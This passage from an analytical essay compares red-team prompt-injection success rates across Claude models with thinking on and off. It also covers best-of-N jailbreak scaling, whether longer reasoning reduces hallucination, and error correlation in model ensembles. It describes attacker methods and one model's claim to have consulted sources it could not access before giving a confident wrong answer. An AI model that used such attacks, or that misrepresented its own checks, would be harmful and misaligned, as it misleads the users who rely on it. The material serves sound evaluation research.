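| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41%* | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29%* | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | – | – | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | – | – | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | – | – |
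| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39%* | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04%* | 2.25% | 4.86% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | – | – |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% | – | – |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% | – | – |

The disclosed error did not affect Opus 4.8, for which the effect of thinking differed between coding and the browser. In coding, thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half, and the attacker broke 23 of the 40 scenarios instead of 38. In the browser, thinking nearly doubled the attack success rate, and attacks worked in 81 of the 129 environments instead of 60. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

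One possible reason is that the red-teamers developed the browser attacks against a model that was thinking. They would then have kept the attacks that worked despite the thinking, and some of those might work less well on a model that answers directly.

The browser comparison is less certain than the coding one. Anthropic runs the browser test in Claude Cowork, where users cannot turn thinking off, so in September it reported browser results only with thinking on. The July test also ran in Cowork, so it is unclear what its "without thinking" rows measured. Opus 4.8's two browser figures differ so much that some setting probably changed, but the small differences for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 may mean nothing.

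In computer use, thinking looks more useful in the September figures than in the July ones. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 20 times as often with thinking off as with it on, and attacks on Sonnet 5 about twice as often. Thinking also halved the success rate on Sonnet 5 of the stronger coding attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The weaker coding attacker had done slightly better against Sonnet 5 with thinking on, but that result comes from only about 24 successes with thinking on and 12 with it off, out of 8,000 attempts each.

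### How much of the difference is noise

In a test with 14 scenarios, a single scenario can strongly affect the overall success rate. If all 200 attempts at one scenario succeeded and every attempt at the other 13 failed, the overall rate would be 7.1 per cent. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.18 to 3.57 per cent, an increase of about 95 successes, which is fewer than half the attempts at a single scenario. The number of scenarios broken rose only from one to four.

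The mislabelled runs provide a check on this. In July, attacks on Sonnet 5 in computer use had a success rate of 2.25 per cent with thinking on and 6.04 per cent in the run that used adaptive thinking by mistake. Thinking was available in both runs, yet the difference between them is larger than the difference between the corrected results for thinking on and off (2.25 and 4.86 per cent). Adaptive thinking may have produced much shorter reasoning chains, or none on some attempts, which would explain part of the difference. If it did not, repeating the test can change the result as much as switching thinking off does.

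The September coding figures for Opus 5 also include responses from the older Opus 4.8, because a filter for cyber-related content passed some requests to it. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 produced 57 per cent of the valid responses attributed to Opus 5. That probably explains why the success rate with thinking on rose from 0.56 per cent in July to 2.68 per cent in September, and it makes both September coding comparisons for Opus 5 hard to use. None of Sonnet 5's requests in that test went to another model, so its results are easier to interpret.

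### Newer models and newer attackers

In July, switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 made a larger difference than turning thinking on or off. With thinking on in both models, the attack success rate fell about 13-fold in coding and computer use and more than eightfold in the browser. Thinking changed Opus 4.8's rates by a factor of 2.5 at most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 came out two months earlier.

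With thinking off, however, the corrected computer-use rate fell only from 6.21 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.57 per cent for Opus 5. Much of Opus 5's advantage in that test may therefore depend on thinking, though 14 scenarios are too few to confirm this.

The comparison between generations is also biased towards newer models. Shade learned its attacks on earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged on later ones, so it may have exploited weaknesses that only the earlier models had. The stronger attacker succeeded on 91 per cent of attempts attributed to Opus 5 with thinking on. Opus 4.8 may have answered many of those requests, but Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. The low rates in July are therefore poor evidence of how well Opus 5 would withstand an attacker that had kept learning.

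Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios used for the test, an advantage that most real attackers lack. Anthropic regards the results as a stress test rather than a forecast. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

Rankings can change with the set of attacks too. In the July card, Anthropic reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4 per cent against Terra and 43.9 per cent against Luna. The order was reversed in OpenAI's tests of injections hidden in emails, web pages and similar material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna.

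Training a model to resist one kind of injection will improve its scores on similar tests with thinking on or off. If thinking then makes little difference, that may be only because training has already dealt with most of the attacks in the test. It does not show that thinking would have made little difference without that training.

### A switch is a crude measure

Tests with thinking on and off do not show how the effect changes with the length of the reasoning. In the OpenAI experiments on o1, some attacks became more successful with a little extra reasoning and failed only with more. A single comparison between "off" and "on" could therefore show attack success either rising or falling. The "on" setting can also involve very little reasoning, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the single-jailbreak test.

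OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available in the company's products and capability evaluations at maximum effort. OpenAI says the lowest settings cover the vast majority of use. This is a sensible way to describe what most users get and what a model can do at its best, but it does not show how the safety results change at higher effort.

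Direct comparisons of thinking on and off may become rarer. Customers cannot switch off thinking in Claude Fable 5.1, so Anthropic tested it only with thinking on. For Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. These results continue the improvement between generations but do not separate the effect of thinking from that of training.

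### One attempt or two hundred

The cards report success both per attempt and per scenario because attackers can use their attempts in different ways. The per-attempt rate matters most when someone sends one malicious email to many people. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, an average of five in every 1,000 such emails would succeed. The per-scenario rate counts a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds, so it matters more when an attacker keeps trying the same target.

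The share of attempts that succeed does not determine the share of scenarios that are broken. In July, with thinking on, 7.03 per cent of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, but 17 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts made on each. The roughly 560 successes all came from the other 23 scenarios, where about 12 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt in every scenario had had a 7.03 per cent chance of success, all 40 would almost certainly have been broken.

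The same thing happens on other benchmarks. The table below compares reported results with those expected if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 computer-use figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from the July card.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
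|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

If attempts were independent, a 0.5 per cent success rate per attempt would give Opus 4.8 a rate of 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7.2 per cent, over 15 attempts. Rounding does not explain the difference from 5.5 per cent, because even a true rate of 0.45 per cent per attempt would give 6.5 per cent. Opus 4.6 would have reached the reported 78.6 per cent after about eight independent attempts instead of 200.

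The reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. In the earlier example of 25 independent attempts at 5 per cent each, the attacker had about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If instead each attempt has a 10 per cent chance in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average is still 5 per cent, but the attacker breaks only about 46 per cent of the scenarios. Further successes against a scenario that is already broken raise the attempt-level rate but not the share of scenarios broken.

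*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studies how differences in difficulty affect best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes N random variations of a refused prompt and needs only one to work. For each prompt, Biroli applies the formula for independent attempts using p, the average chance that a variation succeeds, and then averages the results across all prompts.

Earlier researchers had fitted power laws to such results. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken prompts by the same factor. Biroli argues that this factor changes as the number of attempts grows. In his model, each prompt has a barrier equal to −log p, and these barriers roughly follow a bell curve. Because extremely high barriers are rare, the share of unbroken prompts eventually falls faster than any power law. A developer who fitted a power law to a short test could therefore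 underestimate how many prompts an attacker with many more attempts would break.

Biroli tested the theory on five small open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Fits to up to 100 variations of each prompt predicted the results for 10,000. Most variations added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which ordinary customers cannot do, but the theory's structure also held for random changes to the text. The theory does not cover attackers that learn from their failures, and the experiments did not include prompt injection or reasoning models. The theory still plausibly explains why the chance of at least one success grows more slowly over repeated attempts on Claude and GPT models than it would if the attempts were independent.

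Thinking can also affect the two rates differently. Against the stronger coding attacker, it halved the attempt-level rate on Sonnet 5, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell only from 40 to 36. It would therefore have protected users much better against a single attempt than against a persistent attacker. On Opus 4.8, thinking helped even against 200 attempts, reducing the number of broken coding scenarios from 38 to 23, but only against the older attacker.

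## Does longer reasoning reduce hallucination?

Hallucination can happen without an attacker, so how much reasoning helps depends more on what the model knows than on its rules. Reasoning can remove a false statement only if the model knows, or can work out, something that conflicts with it.

### What reasoning can correct

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give an example from FRAMES, a set of questions that each combine several facts. It asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model that answers at once might say *Wish You Were Here*, a famous album from about the right time. Writing out the steps could expose the mistake:

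1. Picasso died in 1973.
2. *Wish You Were Here* came out in 1975, so it does not fit.
3. *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out in 1973, so that is the answer.

The model needs no new information for this. It only has to put dates it already knows side by side.

Reasoning helps much less with recalling the title of an obscure dissertation. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles, each with the wrong year. One of the chatbots ran DeepSeek-R1, the same reasoning model that reliably counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A model can infer that a machine learning researcher's dissertation probably has "learning" in its title, as all three invented titles did, but this makes a guess more plausible without making it much more likely to be right.

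A model can also use longer reasoning to justify a guess. Zhao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b when a researcher had received an honour from AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. At low reasoning effort, the model considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then wrote about checking the man's CV and the association's online list of fellows, though it had access to neither. It ended "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

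Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias and looked for it in the model's wrong answers on SimpleQA. On average, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7 per cent of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2 per cent at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when the model reasons for longer. But the longer chains had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. A larger share of the chain did come after the wrong answer. Right answers may follow the same pattern, in which case repetition alone is not a sign of bias.

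### A limit on recall

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what extra reasoning can achieve. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while it works on the question, and R its final answer. Without outside sources, T depends on A only through M, and R depends on A only through T. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

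where I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. However long the chain, the final answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the model's weights did. The same holds for a vote over many samples from one model.

A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers, the probability of failing to give the right one is at least

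1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday the model never learned, I(A; M) is 0 and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88 per cent of the time. The bound is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7 per cent of the time, but no amount of reasoning can bring the failure rate below it. Because the bound counts an abstention as a failure, it limits only accuracy. The model can still avoid a hallucination by saying that it does not know.

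Checking its own answer does not help a model that lacks the relevant information, and a longer chain of reasoning would only let it repeat the check. Kalai and colleagues consider a test that uses a model's own probabilities to separate valid statements from an equal number of errors. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test. If the model has no information about a set of birthdays, it sorts them no better than chance and gets half wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it states will be false.

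These results apply only when the model lacks the information. Calderon and colleagues found that models have often stored a fact they fail to recall, and reasoning may then help them recall it. The mathematics does not determine how common each situation is, so this has to be measured in experiments.

### A large benefit in medicine

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting produced a statistically significant reduction in hallucination in 86.4 per cent of their comparisons. That percentage includes reductions of any size and does not measure how much hallucination fell.

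According to the first version of the study, the models answered questions from a benchmark called Med-HALT, either directly or with the words "Let's think step by step" added. Three of the benchmark's tasks test reasoning: judging whether a suggested answer is correct, noticing when none of the listed options is correct, and recognizing a nonsensical question. The other four test memory, for example by asking for the title of a research paper given its identification number.

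In the reasoning tasks, the question contains much of the information the model needs. Extra reasoning should help much less with matching a title to an identification number, because the match is about as arbitrary as a person's birthday. The 86.4 per cent figure combines both kinds of task, so it doesn't show how much extra reasoning helped with each.

The scoring in that version also favoured guessing whenever an answer had more than a 20 per cent chance of being right, because a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point. The formula had no separate category for abstention. Some of the models, such as o1-preview and o3-mini, also reason before they answer without being prompted to, so the added words did not determine whether they reasoned.

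Physicians who examined the remaining errors attributed 64 to 72 per cent of them to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, which suggests that better reasoning could remove many of them. However, the physicians in the first version judged tasks such as putting the events of a published case in order and interpreting its laboratory results. The model was given the case record, so missing knowledge was less likely to cause errors than in questions answered from memory.

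### Turning reasoning on

Pure recall questions are a harder test. Zhao and colleagues ran several models on 800 SimpleQA questions without web access, first with thinking off or at its minimum, then with a little thinking. The table gives both sets of results, with abstentions calculated as the remainder. It omits Claude Sonnet 4 because that model received different prompts in the two modes.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of attempted answers that were right |
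|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 8% → 9% |

With an average of fewer than 500 reasoning tokens per question, GPT-5 attempted more questions, got twice as many right and made fewer errors. We would expect this if the facts were already in the model and it needed a little written reasoning to retrieve them.

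The two Qwen models also made fewer errors, but only because they abstained more often; they recalled no more than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead attempted far more questions and was right on about the same share of them, so it gave roughly two extra wrong answers for every extra right one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, it is worthwhile only for users who would accept an answer with about a one-in-three chance of being right.

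### Adding more reasoning

Further reasoning had much less effect. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA, FRAMES and FACTS Parametric, a set of questions that resemble ordinary web searches. They raised the effort setting on six models and the token budget on three. They used budget forcing on the other five, adding "Wait" up to 12 times. They instructed most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

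Longer reasoning hardly changed accuracy for most models. The reasoning of o4-mini grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, which fits the idea that multi-step questions need some reasoning, but only up to a point.

Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, they rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Combined with the earlier table, these results show that the share of questions GPT-5 answered wrongly fell from about 24 per cent at minimal effort to 15 per cent at low effort, then returned to 24 per cent after much longer reasoning. Comparing only minimal effort with much longer reasoning would show no change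 in wrong answers, even though accuracy roughly doubled.

Nearly all the extra errors came from questions the models had abstained on when they reasoned less. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0 per cent of the new wrong answers at high effort replaced an abstention at low effort. Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers with longer reasoning. The share fell by 4.4 percentage points for Grok-3 mini at high effort, and by about 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B when its reasoning chains grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. But of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it abstained on 93.1 per cent and answered only 6.9 per cent correctly.

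An honest "I don't know" is still better for the user than a falsehood. But a developer can often get a model to abstain more with an instruction, which costs far less than generating thousands of reasoning tokens.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did gain over six points of accuracy on SimpleQA as their reasoning budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to reasoning being cut off at the smaller budgets. In one case, Flash had to recall the amount of a bail bond set in 2006. It ran out of tokens and abstained when limited to 256, but with 512 it finished reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. The very small budget made Flash look cautious, much as a 100-token limit probably made some models look vulnerable in the prompt injection tests.

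The experiments ran between June 2025 and March 2026, so they exclude models released since. They also cover only questions with short answers. Reasoning has more chances to help with longer answers, because a model can check their many claims against one another.

### What leaderboards measure

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent test of hallucination in current models. Jackson and colleagues define its hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Partly correct answers are accurate but too imprecise, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. The researchers give the models no tools and tell them in the prompt that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

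In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, it had reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The models come from three developers, who trained them on different data and probably taught them to abstain to different degrees. Any of those differences could produce the gap, so these results do not show that heavy reasoning makes models hallucinate. In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4, both reasoning models, had the same accuracy of 39 per cent but hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent.

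Even for a single model, the hallucination rate can be a misleading measure of the effect of reasoning effort, because its denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, shrinks as the model improves. On FRAMES, GPT-5 answered 14.6 per cent of questions correctly and 10.4 per cent wrongly at minimal effort, and 64.9 and 15.4 per cent at low effort. By the AA-Omniscience formula, its hallucination rate rose from 12 to 44 per cent. Yet the share of its attempted answers that were right also rose, from 58 to 81 per cent, and few users would prefer the minimal-effort version. A fair comparison would require running GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon on the same questions at every effort setting and publishing all four counts.

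Developers' announcements have a similar problem. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports that factual errors on an internal OpenAI benchmark fell from 53.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, both at low reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also presents factuality as an improvement in the new model. The benchmark result suggests that a developer can greatly reduce errors without long reasoning, but it does not show whether longer reasoning would reduce them further.

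Another comparison that seems to count against reasoning is between three OpenAI models that all reason before they answer. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* cites *New York Times* figures for their hallucination rates on SimpleQA, which were 44 per cent for o1, 51 per cent for the newer o3 and 79 per cent for o4-mini. Since all three reason, the differences must come largely from something else, such as o4-mini's smaller size or its tendency to guess.

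*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) compared 15 models on medical questions and found an average hallucination rate of 68.7 per cent for those with explicit reasoning and 64.7 per cent for the others. It suggests that a false premise early in a chain of reasoning can spread to later steps. That may well happen, but four points is a small difference between two groups of unrelated models, given that open models averaged about ten points worse than proprietary ones in the same test. Kim and colleagues' comparison is more informative because each model served as its own control.

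### Why models guess

If the same extra reasoning makes one model guess and another abstain, the cause is probably what their training rewarded. Most benchmarks favour a guess over "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that this shapes the models themselves. After pretraining, developers train a model further and judge the result by these benchmarks, so they end up favouring versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues also argue that adding a few hallucination tests changes little as long as the tests developers care about most still penalise abstention.

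AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers by subtracting them from right ones in its main score, the Omniscience Index. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

Longer reasoning could help a model recognise that it is unsure, but this is not enough if training has taught it to answer anyway. Training that rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for abstaining may also shape the reasoning itself, by encouraging chains that end in an answer. The behaviour of gpt-oss-20b, which searched for support until it was confident enough to reply, fits this account, though Zhao and colleagues did not test what caused it.

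Zhao and colleagues tested models without an instruction to abstain. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to more than 90 per cent of questions, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to more than 70 per cent. More reasoning did not consistently reduce errors in any model they tested.

Thinking combined with an instruction did better, at least for Qwen3-8B. With the instruction but no thinking, the model still answered 77.1 per cent of questions wrongly. With both, it answered 30.0 per cent wrongly and got about as many right as it had without thinking. This resembles the results for prompt injection, where longer reasoning helped models apply a rule they had been given.

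The same instruction had too strong an effect on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. When told to answer only if sure, they abstained on over 80 per cent of questions, so the team dropped the instruction for them. "Sure" is vague, and the models seem to have learned different meanings for it. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would give them all the same threshold. It remains an open question whether longer reasoning would then help a model judge if its confidence meets that threshold, and this is more useful to ask than whether reasoning reduces errors on average.

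### Reasoning with web search

Many products let a model search the web while it reasons. A search brings in outside facts, so the model is no longer limited to what it can recall.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of obscure facts that usually take several searches to find. With the tool, more reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without it, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy did not change and its wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

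The same setting therefore had opposite effects on errors, depending on whether the model could search. Reasoning does not explain all of the improvement with search, though. A model at higher effort can also run more searches and read more pages, and the extra pages may account for much of the gain. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving the model a fixed set of documents and varying only how long it reasons about them.

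Developers' figures often combine the two effects. OpenAI compared four models on ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled.

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about half as many false claims as gpt-5-main, which answers without extended reasoning. Its responses also contained more correct claims, so it did not reduce errors by saying less. But o3, also a reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. Reasoning with web access is evidently not enough by itself to reduce false claims, and the models' training must explain part of GPT-5's advantage. The thinking model may also have searched more often or read more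 carefully, but we cannot tell from these figures which it did.

Retrieved material helps only if the model uses it well. Kim and colleagues found that adding medical sources could help less when a model had difficulty reconciling them with what it had already learned. Adding search to reduce hallucination also exposes the model to more prompt injections, because attackers can write pages that the model reads.

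## When the errors of different models cancel out

Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that a model never learned, but a second model may have learned it from different data. A group of models gains less in this way the more often its members fail on the same questions.

### Three voters

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) gives conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions: the voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, and decide independently.

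Suppose three models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and fail independently. The majority is right in two cases:

1. All three models are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512.
2. Exactly two models are right, which has a probability of 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384.

If three models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, so voting cuts the error rate from 20 to 10.4 per cent. For three models with accuracy p, the majority's accuracy is 3p² − 2p³. A majority vote of nine models with 80 per cent accuracy would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, and the error rate would keep falling towards zero as more were added.

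If all three models always give the same answer on half of the questions, voting changes nothing there, and the error rate stays at 20 per cent. On the other half, where their errors are independent, voting still lowers it to 10.4 per cent. The overall error rate is the average of the two, 15.2 per cent, so voting gives only half the improvement it would if the models were independent on every question.

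Error correlation, written ρ, measures this sharing. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer 0, ρ is the ordinary correlation between two models' scores. When their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the probability that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The product e₁e₂ is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the rest comes from correlation. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so any two of the models are both wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12 per cent of questions, three times the rate for independent models.

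### How many votes a panel is worth

The same idea gives a simple measure of how much a large panel helps. Suppose each of n models has scores with variance σ², and the scores of every pair of models have correlation ρ.

1. The variance of the sum of the scores is nσ² from the individual models plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs.
2. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
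3. The average of m independent scores has a variance of σ²/m.
4. Setting the two variances equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This m is the effective number of votes. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by n gives m = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, so if ρ is positive, m can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 9 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
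| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Repeated samples from one model quickly reach such a limit. For K models that each give M answers, *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective number of answers at KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. With four models, four answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 16 answers are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones. But this formula treats answers from different models as independent. If they had a correlation of 0.39, the 16 answers would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

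The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, so it applies directly to averaged numerical forecasts. It only approximates majority voting, where the result depends on whether more than half the models are wrong. The table shows three ways three models could fail. In every row, each model is right 80 per cent of the time, each pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the panel has 1.5 effective votes.

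| Pattern of errors | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models fail alone or all together | 64% | 24% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Models share errors on half of the questions | 65.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| Models mostly fail in pairs | 72% | 0% | 24% | 4% | 28% |

In the last row, voting is worse than asking one model, because two wrong models often outvote a right one. Pairwise correlations cannot distinguish these cases.

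Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that in a group of three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This share ranges from 4 to 12 per cent in the table. It matters because a method that chooses among the models' answers cannot give a correct answer to these questions.

### Why separate work leads to shared failures

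Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote among the outputs. The technique relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained why programs can fail together even if the teams never speak to each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

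E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs' failures were independent, the probability that both fail on the same input would be (E[θ])², where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Extra votes can also reduce accuracy when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose three-quarters of questions are easy, and each model gets 95 per cent of these right but only 35 per cent of the hard ones. Each model's overall accuracy is again 80 per cent, and the models fail independently on any particular question.

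| Models voting | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 28.2% | 81.5% |
| 9 | Nearly 100% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 75% |

A vote among three models is slightly more accurate than a single model, but a vote among nine is less accurate. Adding voters makes the more popular answer more certain to win, and on the hard questions that answer is wrong. Voting may therefore not help even when average accuracy is well above 50 per cent. An attacker who makes most models fail on a chosen input deliberately creates such a hard question.

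Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

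The programs were reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on two inputs. The researchers rejected the independence assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level. The result comes from student programmers working on one problem, but it shows that separate authorship alone does not make failures independent.

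Using deliberately different development methods may reduce shared failures. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), extended the theory to programs from two different development processes, A and B. The probability that both programs fail is E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The equivalent for language models would be training methods that produce models with difficulty on different questions.

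### How often language models fail together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-votes formula to nine models from seven families (developers' lines of related models). The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

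All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed among themselves. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings.

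Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 developers on questions with checkable answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The last two columns below give the formula's results for the average correlations these papers report.

| Test | Models | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
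| Mixed, mostly easy questions (Chen) | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions (Chen) | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics problems (Chen) | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
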